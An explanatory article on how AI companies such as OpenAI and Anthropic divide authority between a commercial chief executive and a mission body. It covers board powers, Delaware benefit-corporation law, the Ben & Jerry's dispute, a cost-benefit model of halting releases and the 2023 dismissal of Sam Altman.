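# Dividing commercial and mission leadership in AI companies

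## What do a commercial leader and a mission leader each do?

Some AI companies divide authority between two parties. A chief executive runs the business, which sells products and raises money from investors, while a separate body, such as a nonprofit board or a trust, is responsible for keeping the business to a public purpose. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, that body is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that sits above the business. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors.

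The commercial leader is the executive responsible for a company's products, revenue and investors, usually the chief executive. The mission body is the nonprofit, foundation, trust or board committee with a purpose other than profit, and the mission leader is its chair or executive director. The law defines boards of directors but neither kind of leader, so much of the subject concerns who sits on a board, who put them there and whose interests they must serve.

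### The chief executive's job and the board above it

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, which govern OpenAI's business and many other American companies, the board manages or directs the company's affairs unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) provides otherwise. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, a state guide, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions, so even a very powerful chief executive formally answers to the board.

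Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation or purpose they serve. Loyalty means not using the seat for personal gain, and care means becoming informed before deciding and reading critically what management provides. Delaware courts generally uphold a decision, even one that turns out badly, if the directors had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith. This applies whether a board dismisses a successful chief executive or keeps a poor one.

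Below the board, the commercial leader decides what to sell, recruits people to build and sell it, and raises the money to run the company until sales cover its costs. A chief executive delegates much of this work. For example, Dali Rajic joined OpenAI as chief revenue officer in the late summer of 2026 and within a month had hired a head of worldwide sales from SpaceX (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*).

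Raising capital is harder to hand over, and in AI it has shaped nearly everything else. By its own account, OpenAI (2024) turned to products because it needed capital. It began in 2015 as a research laboratory with no products, funded by donations that included $137 million in cash. By 2019 it estimated that it would need about $10 billion, so it created a for-profit arm, which raised a little over $100 million and then $1 billion from Microsoft. By 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn money before it could raise more, so it built its first product. ChatGPT followed in 2022. In a May 2025 letter to employees, published by OpenAI (2025), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the work required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

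Investors who supply such sums receive shares, which usually carry one vote each on matters such as the election of directors. Some companies also issue a class of shares with more votes, sometimes 10 or even 50 each, as FINRA's *Supervoters and Stocks* explains. Founders like this arrangement because they can sell most of a company and still control it. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, written by staff at the US markets regulator, warns that such arrangements can make it difficult or impossible for public shareholders to influence the company. A company can also give a mission body control by creating a controlling share class, which carries the right to choose directors, and giving it to a nonprofit or a trust that owns little or no other stock in the company.

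An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. The company must publish a prospectus describing its business, risks and management, and then quarterly and annual accounts. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised more than $85 billion in its June 2026 offering. An IPO also brings in many owners who may never have considered the company's mission, which is one reason people who care about the mission try to settle voting rights beforehand.

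### Why AI companies face the question

Most companies manage with a chief executive and a board, and nobody proposes adding a separate leader to protect their purpose. Leading AI companies are unusual because they profess a public purpose, need investors' money on the scale just described, and say their own product could do serious harm.

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's legal purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Before Anthropic's stock offering, Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that this commitment might lead some investors to value the stock lower. The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund defences against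 disease outbreaks, including ones that AI makes possible. When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined its board in September 2026, he said in a statement the foundation published that alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, is a difficult technical problem that remains unsolved even as capabilities have advanced very rapidly.

Suppose a new model is ready to release, but some of the staff think it needs another three months of testing. The delay would reduce revenue and might unsettle investors. If the same person makes the decision and answers for revenue, the mission depends on that person's willingness to take the loss.

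A serious objection is that in AI the business is the mission. Altman's 2025 letter described offering ChatGPT to so many people as one of the most direct ways the company could imagine of fulfilling OpenAI's purpose. On that view, a chief executive who sells more AI is already doing the mission leader's work, and a second leader would only slow it down. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which criticizes the company's change of structure, argues that building AGI and ensuring that people build it safely are different things. It cites a commitment in OpenAI's charter, the statement of its principles, to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it. That commitment would be very unwelcome to someone whose job is revenue. The example seems to show that the two aims can conflict, but not how often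 they do, and on an ordinary working day they may not.

### What the legal forms do and don't provide

A nonprofit exists for a purpose and has no owners entitled to its profits. Under American tax rules, set out in the IRS's *Exemption requirements section 501(c)(3) organizations*, a charity must operate exclusively for exempt purposes, and its earnings may not benefit any private shareholder or individual. Its directors owe their duty to the charitable purpose. This structure protects a mission well, but OpenAI could not simply stay a nonprofit because investors want shares and a nonprofit has none to sell.

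A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders, but the *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions of the Delaware Code require its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's business and Anthropic both take this form.

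In July 2026 a Delaware court ruled for the first time on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors. A private company had accepted financing that would raise the investors' holding from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, and other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated it. The court dismissed the claims. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, explain that directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best value for shareholders, whereas these directors had to balance all three interests. The court also applied a lenient statutory test. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duty if it is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve it.

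Directors who want to put the mission ahead of some profit therefore have good legal protection. The same test would seem to protect directors who consider the mission but give it little weight. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over how directors balance mission and profit, and only if together they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need only report to its shareholders. The statute puts nobody in particular in charge of the mission, and instead gives the same board and chief executive more to consider. A company that wants a person or body to speak only for the mission has to add one itself.

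### The mission leader's two jobs

A mission body can oversee the company by watching what it builds and how, and stepping in when commercial pressure threatens its purpose. It can also give money away. People often confuse these two quite different kinds of work.

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business and also spends its own resources on charitable programmes, as the company described in *Built to benefit everyone*. It oversees the company largely through its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. Committee members need technical judgement, access to what the company knows about its models, and the courage to refuse a release. Making grants requires a different kind of organisation. In March 2026 Taylor, the Foundation's chair, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year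 on life sciences, jobs, communities and what it calls AI resilience. Taylor also named programme heads and a finance chief. In August the Foundation was advertising more than 20 further roles, including a head of grant operations.

The Foundation was also looking for an executive director. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported in June that the post was still empty, and described it as a job running the philanthropy. The title sounds like the chief executive's counterpart, but someone in that post could work on Alzheimer's research and community grants without ever seeing a safety evaluation. The chief executive's counterpart, if there is one, may be a committee chair who is little known outside the field.

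The two jobs can also conflict. The OpenAI Foundation's board may have to stop releases by the company whose success funds the Foundation's work on curing disease. Most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in that company, which was 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, at the restructuring of October 2025. It also holds a warrant, a contractual right to more shares, which pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when caution might be better for the public. The concern has some merit, but it applies to any charity that holds one company's stock, and a stake also gives the overseers a reason to care whether the company survives.

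### How a rich nonprofit can oversee nothing

The clearest illustration is a plan that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and later dropped. The for-profit would have become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI’s operations and business". The nonprofit would have hired its own leaders and staff and pursued charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it would be one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history, which was probably true. Press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at around $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates at 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation.

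If the company had rushed out a dangerous model, that nonprofit would have had only the rights of a minority shareholder. It could have voted its shares, but it would have been outvoted. It might also have paid for independent research on the model, since outside evidence can embarrass a company into changing course. But neither the nonprofit nor the researchers it funded could have ordered the company to do anything.

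OpenAI gave up the plan in May 2025, after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and said the nonprofit would keep control. Under the arrangement it completed that October, the Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can block safety decisions by withholding its approval. The Foundation has far more money than the 2024 plan was reported to offer, but its control of the company comes from these rights. By contrast, Anthropic's trustees choose most of the company's board but have no financial stake in the company.

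### Four degrees of division

Companies can separate the commercial and mission roles to a greater or lesser degree:

- One person holds both roles, and the chief executive answers for the mission along with the revenue.
- Two executives work inside one company, one of them responsible for the business and the other for the mission.
- Two entities exist, a company and a mission body, with overlapping boards made up largely of the same people.
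- Two entities exist, and each has its own board and its own leader.

Organisations don't always fit a single model. OpenAI consists of a foundation and a company with overlapping boards. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of the financial executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Altman runs the company and is also a director of the Foundation. But the company has also had its own mission executive, Joshua Achiam, whom an OpenAI write-up of an October 2025 event lists as Head of Mission Alignment.

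In *Our structure*, OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards on the grounds that the mission and commercial success should advance together and that governance should not be fragmented. Directors who sit on both boards also know what the company is doing, which outsiders may struggle to find out. But they owe a duty to the mission on one board and a duty to balance interests that include shareholders' on the other. *Not For Private Gain* doubts that even conscientious directors could keep these duties apart consistently. If the directors came to think mainly as company directors, the Foundation's power to replace the company's board would mean very little, because they would be deciding whether to replace themselves.

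A company can divide titles without dividing power, so the list is not a scale from weak oversight to strong. The December 2024 plan would have given the nonprofit its own leaders, staff and work, but ended its control of the company. An ordinary company with no mission officer still has a board that can dismiss the chief executive at any time. A head of mission whom the chief executive appointed and can dismiss may argue, write memos and resign in public, but cannot stop a release that the chief executive wants.

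## What powers can a mission body hold over a chief executive?

A mission body can stop a release only if the company's certificate of incorporation, a contract or a trust agreement gives it the power to do so. Delaware law lets a certificate define and limit the powers of directors and shareholders in almost any way that does not conflict with the state's other laws. Mission bodies' powers therefore vary a good deal between companies, and a body can hold one power without the others.

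### Choosing and removing directors

Whoever elects most of a company's directors can in time have a board that shares its views, and a board can replace the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court has described shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form", in a passage that Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted in a follow-up letter about OpenAI's restructuring. Shareholders elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions such as a merger. Shareholders, including a foundation or trust that votes as one, do not manage the company, so they do not hire staff or set release dates.

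If a mission body that elects directors wants the chief executive removed, it usually has to persuade those directors to do it. If they refuse, it can replace them and ask the new directors. It cannot simply give directors orders, because each one owes a fiduciary duty. In a public benefit corporation, directors elected by the mission body have the same duty to balance interests as those elected by investors. Not For Private Gain points out that some directors might conclude that this duty favours profit in a particular case. The mission body could dismiss them, but their successors would face the same facts and the same duty, and might make the same choice even if they lost their seats for it. That is true, but the July 2026 Delaware ruling suggests that directors have wide latitude, so a mission body that chooses its directors carefully will probably find some who can lawfully agree with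 it.

Drafters can also let the mission body dismiss the chief executive directly. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this before 2025. The nonprofit owned a small company that had the legal authority to run the business entities, as general partner of one and manager of another. This allowed the nonprofit's own board to dismiss the chief executive, as it did in 2023. When OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a corporation, Not For Private Gain asked for the nonprofit to have an express power to fire executives as well as directors, because ordinary voting control would not extend to executives.

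A board majority may also be too small to approve some matters. Anthropic's certificate, as it stood in early 2026, allowed some matters to require the votes of at least 61 percent of the directors, or else the vote of one particular director, apparently the one elected by certain investors. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that a mission body electing four of seven directors has only 57 percent of the votes, so on those matters its directors can defeat a proposal but cannot pass one alone. Anthropic has not published the list of matters.

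### Approval rights and the power to halt a release

An approval right lets its holder block a decision even without a majority of shares or board seats, because the company cannot act until the holder consents. Aprill and colleagues discuss a 2004 American tax ruling on a joint venture to train teachers, set up by a university and a company that specialised in interactive video. Each owned half of the venture and chose three of its six directors, so the university could not outvote its partner. But the founding documents gave the university alone the right to approve the curriculum, the training materials, the instructors and the standards for completing a course, which were the decisions that made the training educational. The partners shared the other decisions, and the tax authority concluded that the venture served the university's educational purpose.

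An AI company could reserve decisions in the same way, such as the tests a model must pass or any change to its safety policy. But lawyers have to write the list of reserved decisions in advance, and a determined company may find a route it does not cover. The best-documented case is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, an independent board kept responsibility for its social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. In 2021 the board decided not to renew a licence in Israel. Renewal required Ben & Jerry's consent, but Fried and Reiter report that Unilever gave the licensee everything he needed to keep selling there permanently. Approval rights also only let their holder block actions, so a mission body could refuse a release but could not make the company do safety research.

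Under a power to halt, a product goes out unless the holder steps in, so the holder has to notice the problem in time. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has this power. Under the conditions that the attorneys general attached to the 2025 restructuring, it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Fried and Reiter think the committee's veto could apply to a wide range of decisions, because many AI projects raise safety questions. That depends on committee members reading "safety" broadly, and managers with a launch date to meet will tend to read it narrowly.

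A power over releases alone does not cover training a model or using it inside the company. It also does not bind the people who built the model, who can take the work to a competitor or start their own company if the committee stops a project.

### Information, staff and money

The power to halt a release is of little use to a mission body that learns of the release afterwards. According to a Wall Street Journal account that Fried and Reiter cite, OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. A mission body can ask for test results before the company sets a release date, for the right to question safety staff without an executive in the room, or for a period of notice. The length of notice matters. Under Anthropic's early 2026 certificate, its trust was entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions, which is long enough to read the papers and call a lawyer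 but not to commission an independent evaluation.

Even with good access, a mission body mostly reads material prepared by the people it oversees. A chief executive can leave a false impression without lying, for example by sending 400 pages the night before a meeting. The body therefore needs its own technical staff who can repeat the company's tests, and lawyers who do not also work for the company.

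A mission body needs staff and lawyers, and somebody has to pay them. At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever appointed the chief executive and so controlled the employees, which left the independent board with no staff of its own to carry out its decisions. Unilever also gave about $5 million a year to the related charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. It stopped the funding in June 2025, saying that the trustees had resisted basic oversight and had not cooperated with its auditors. Unilever may have had good reason to want an audit. But an overseer that depends on an annual payment from the company can lose it in the middle of a dispute, when it most needs lawyers. A fixed budget that the company cannot withdraw would be safer, and an endowment would be safer still, unless it consisted of the company's own stock.

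### Shares and changes to the rules

A large stake need not give a nonprofit control of a company, as OpenAI's abandoned 2024 plan showed, so the size of the stake may indicate the nonprofit's motive better than its power. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) distinguishes between nonprofits that control a company for its income and nonprofits that control one so that the business itself follows the mission. A nonprofit that wants income has roughly the same interest as the other shareholders, while one that wants the business to behave in a certain way may have to vote for decisions that reduce its own dividends. In Eldar and Ørberg's reading, OpenAI's 2025 restructuring appears to be a move towards control for income, because the nonprofit received a large stake and new plans for spending the proceeds.

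All the other powers depend on who can change the rules. For example, a mission body that elects four of seven directors loses its majority if the company adds two seats and lets investors fill them, even though no director has been removed. To prevent this, Anthropic's certificate required the trust's consent to change the number of directors, unless the trust elected at least half of any new ones.

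Ben & Jerry's had no such protection, or at least its new owner acted as if it didn't. Unilever separated its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025, and Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. This immediately made the chair and two other independent directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving a board of two company appointees. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

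A company can also deliberately give investors power over the rules. Fried and Reiter describe an arrangement at Anthropic in which a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' agreement. The company had not disclosed the threshold. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and approve of it because it discourages trustees from acting unreasonably. It probably also discourages trustees from taking reasonable actions that would infuriate investors, and Fried and Reiter accept that it weakens the trustees' power to pursue the mission.

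### One release and seven directors

An invented company can show how the powers combine. Its board has seven directors, four elected by a mission body and three by investors, and decides by simple majority. The chief executive has no seat on the board, but the board has left releases to the chief executive, who therefore decides first in every version of the example. The chief executive wants a 1 March release for a model that should bring in $2 billion in its first year. The mission body's leader, or whoever is responsible for the mission, thinks the model is unsafe and wants three more months of testing, which would cost about $500 million in sales.

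Suppose the chief executive also chairs the mission body. Nobody else has the job of objecting. A worried engineer could write to the directors, and four of them would have the legal power to order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. But they are unlikely to use it, because those four owe their seats to a body that the chief executive leads. If two of them defer to the chief executive, the board backs the release by five votes to two.

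Now suppose the company has a separate head of mission, who works alongside the chief executive. If the chief executive overrules the head of mission's objection at a management meeting, the four directors can still reverse the decision by four votes to three, provided they hear about the disagreement. That depends on whether the head of mission may go to the board without permission, and on who can dismiss the head of mission. If only the board can, the chief executive cannot dismiss the head of mission before the directors meet.

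With two entities and overlapping boards, the mission body might have a board of five, made up of the company's four mission-elected directors and one outsider. The four already know about the tests from company meetings and can stop the release the same afternoon by four votes to three on the company's board. But suppose two of them favour the release, and the company's board approves it by five to two. If the mission body has an approval right, its own board must now vote. The four directors will probably split two to two again, leaving the outsider with the deciding vote. Without the outsider, a second vote by the same people would add very little.

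If the boards are completely separate, five trustees who have no seats at the company elect its four mission directors. Again two of the four are persuaded to support the release, and the board approves it by five to two. The trustees can replace those two directors with people who would help pass a delay by four to three, but they must first find two qualified people willing to join the board during a dispute. The new directors must also study the evidence before they vote, because the law protects only informed decisions. This could easily take a month, too late to stop a release that is ten days away. If the trustees can halt a release themselves, three of them can do so in one meeting, without removing the chief executive or any director.

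The voting rule can matter as much as the structure. Suppose the mission body has four of the seven board seats, and the company's certificate requires five votes to overrule the chief executive on a release. The mission body's directors cannot stop a release by themselves, even if they are unanimous. If the certificate instead requires five votes to approve a release, any three directors can stop it.

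### Why a legal power may go unused

Aprill and colleagues warn that even the most careful structure is "for naught" unless the directors fulfil their duties. A mission body may fail to act because its directors are timid or friendly with the chief executive, but a brave and independent body may also have sound reasons not to use its powers.

Let p be the probability that releasing the model now would cause a serious harm that a halt would prevent, and let H be the size of that harm. A halt avoids an expected harm of p × H. But a fight with the chief executive also damages the mission, because researchers may leave, investors may withdraw, and the company may become too weak to do the work the mission body cares about. If C is the size of that damage, the body should halt the release only if p × H is greater than C.

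Suppose a mission body is deciding whether to halt the release of a model that could cause $50 billion of harm. The company is worth $10 billion to the mission, apart from its share price, and the body sees a 20 percent chance that a public fight would destroy it, so the expected loss from a fight is $2 billion. If the model has a 2 percent chance of causing the harm, the expected harm is $1 billion and the body holds back. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected harm is $2.5 billion and the body acts. The break-even point is 4 percent. If there is an even chance that another company will soon release an equally dangerous model anyway, a halt prevents only half the expected harm, and the break-even point rises to 8 percent.

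The size of C depends on who can hurt the company by leaving. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions against shareholders but overlooked a more dangerous group, which it calls "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who have a stake in future profits and provide something the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell, but a few hundred AI researchers can threaten to move to a competitor, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Cloud providers supply the computing, and Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. OpenAI's employees and investors had signed agreements putting the mission before profit, but this did not reduce what they stood to lose.

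C grows again when the mission body's own wealth is company stock. If the invented body funds its grants from $40 billion in shares, a public fight that lowers the share price by 10 percent would leave it $4 billion less for grants. If the body counts a dollar of lost grants as equal to a dollar of harm, C rises from $2 billion to $6 billion, and the break-even probability rises from 4 percent to 12 percent. A 5 percent risk of disaster, which justified a halt before, would no longer justify one.

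Owning stock also gives the body a reason to be careful, because a disaster would hurt the share price. If the disaster halved the value of the stake, the body would lose another $20 billion, raising H to $70 billion and lowering the break-even point to about 8.6 percent. That is still more than double the figure for a body without shares. A body with no stake, such as Anthropic's trust, avoids this part of the problem, although its trustees still have to think about researchers and investors.

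A real board couldn't estimate these quantities this precisely, and its figure for p might be wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison still suggests that milder powers will be used more often. A private request for three more weeks of testing might do only $100 million of damage to the mission, so a risk of 0.2 percent would justify it. A body whose only real power is to dismiss the chief executive, directly or through directors, can justify acting only when the risk is much more serious.

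A body can also misjudge C. Fried and Reiter argue that critics worry too much about overseers who do too little and not enough about overseers who do too much. They say the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI's board in 2023 both hurt or endangered investors and set back their own missions. Two cases are limited evidence, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. But both boards seem to have acted without a good estimate of what the other side could do to them.

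*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* proposes reducing C at its source by changing how companies pay employees. Employees could receive more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents, so that a delay for safety would no longer look like a pay cut. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that whoever measures it gains power over everyone's pay, and that share awards usually run for about three years while some of the dangers may take much longer to appear. It also considers paying employees in cash instead of shares, using money borrowed on terms that punish the company for abandoning its mission. Few lenders would accept such terms for the sums that AI companies need.

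### Arguments for and against separate leaders

The main argument for giving the mission its own leader and board is that it removes a conflict of interest. People who answer for revenue, or sit on a board that does, will find reasons to think a profitable model is safe, though they may be sincere. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, critics make this case against OpenAI's overlapping boards and point to the fully independent board of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug maker. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Eldar and Ørberg count Novo Nordisk among the companies that a nonprofit controls for income, and its foundation seldom has to choose between the business and the mission.

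Eldar and Ørberg argue that the law should put more weight on independence from investors with a financial interest in the business than on independence from founders or donors. On this view, a mission leader with a large personal holding of company stock is badly placed to oversee the company, even with a separate board, while a founder who had given up every share might do it well.

Separation also has drawbacks, most obviously that the mission body knows less about the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests speculatively that OpenAI's nonprofit board was too far from the company's daily life in 2023 to sense how staff and Microsoft would react. It finds that research on foundation-owned companies is mixed. Some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to help the foundation resist commercial pressure, but the companies also do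 well when the foundation's directors feel like owners, which is difficult for people who rarely see the business.

Separate bodies are also slower, as the trustees searching for two new directors would discover. Delay can be acceptable in a body meant to make a company hesitate, but it does harm when the company urgently needs to fix something or withdraw a product.

Rival claims to authority may be the hardest drawback to reduce. When Ben & Jerry's announced in July 2021 that it would end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories, the chief executive whom Unilever had appointed added a line saying that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent board had not agreed to that line and told NBC so. Customers, staff and the licensee heard two versions of company policy from two bodies that each claimed the right to set it. A separate board can get better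 information if the company grants it access and it hires people who understand it, but clear drafting helps less with rival claims to authority. Unilever and the independent board had a detailed written division of powers and kept their disagreements private for two decades, but the board still sued Unilever twice.

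## What did the 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive change?

Unlike the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI never had to go to court over its powers. On Friday 17 November 2023 its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without needing anyone's consent. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out gave up their seats. The dispute left an unusual amount of evidence because many of those involved later testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company.

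### How the roles stood before

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a nonprofit research company with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. It had no product or investors, so there was no commercial side to lead.

Musk left the board in February 2018. A year later the nonprofit set up a company that could take investors' money. The company capped what each investor could earn, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). An investor who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion. That is a loose cap by ordinary standards, though OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds and thought that success would create far more value than it owed to investors and staff.

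The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. These rules addressed financial stakes but did much less about directors who worked for the chief executive. Altman ran the company and sat on the board that oversaw him. The board's chair, Greg Brockman, was also the company's president, so the mission leader reported to the commercial leader.

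In 2019 the board had eight members, five of them outsiders. By November 2023 three of those outsiders had left and one had joined, leaving six members. Three were employees: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Removing the chief executive took a majority of four, so the outsiders needed at least one employee to vote with them.

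### Five days in November

Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a series of departures had led to this. One of the outside directors, probably D'Angelo, asked him for evidence. Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo by disappearing email, accusing Altman of persistent lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

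On 16 November Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors' work. The announcement gave no example. Brockman was to lose the chair but keep his job; he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people had left, including the director of research.

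Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he could not get clear answers from the directors about why they had dismissed Altman and that he feared a mass departure, Courthouse News reported. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar.

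OpenAI's remaining executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. As Sutskever remembered the meeting, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. She had a point, since OpenAI's charter already committed it to stop competing with another safety-conscious project in some circumstances, so the company's survival could not be its whole purpose. Her reply was still alarming for employees to hear from a director.

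That weekend the board also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put them in charge of OpenAI. The talks ended almost immediately over practical obstacles. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more supportive of the merger than he was, Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner has said she did not initiate the call and that he misremembers the directors' support.

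On Sunday the directors said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They also replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Field describes text messages from that night which show that the two sides were already bargaining over who would sit on the board. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree to a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Murati told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit.

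More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had changed sides, also signed. With Altman and Brockman gone, four directors remained. The three outsiders among them could still have outvoted Sutskever, but they agreed to a settlement.

OpenAI announced on 29 November that Altman had returned as chief executive without a seat on the board. Bret Taylor became chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined, and D'Angelo stayed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, and the new board promised an independent review.

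### What the review found and what the former directors say

The law firm WilmerHale spent three months on the review, read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the November announcement had stated the board's reasons accurately, and that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. They had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that the decision fell within the board's broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

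That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because hardly anything a chief executive does obliges a board to dismiss him, and a board may reasonably dismiss someone it no longer believes. The review's independence can also be questioned, because Taylor and Summers, who commissioned it, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but that he had been too far removed to judge the investigation. OpenAI kept the full report private, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

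Two months later, Toner said in an interview, summarised in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, that the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them. She said he had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about safety and had lied to other directors about her when he wanted her off the board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that in late 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was then preparing. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

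McCauley testified in 2026 about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, as Piedmont Exedra reported, and about growing doubts that the nonprofit's board was exercising meaningful oversight. Altman said at the trial that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The review and the former directors contradict each other less than they first appear to. Toner and McCauley said that they could no longer find out whether a product was dangerous, not that they dismissed Altman because a particular one was. WilmerHale called that a breakdown of trust and set it apart from safety, which fairly describes what prompted the vote. But a board whose main job is to oversee safety depends on what the chief executive tells it, so a loss of trust is a safety problem for that board even when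 every product is sound. Murati's evidence points away from safety as a motive. She testified that Altman said opposite things to different people, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), but she described her own concerns as entirely about management.

### Why the board gave way

Altman lost his job on the day the directors chose, two interim chief executives took office in turn, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote. A speaker on Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, a podcast about the company, therefore overstated the case in saying that these events showed the board to be "toothless". But the directors had no way to make people work for someone else, and it would have been hard to write a rule that gave them one.

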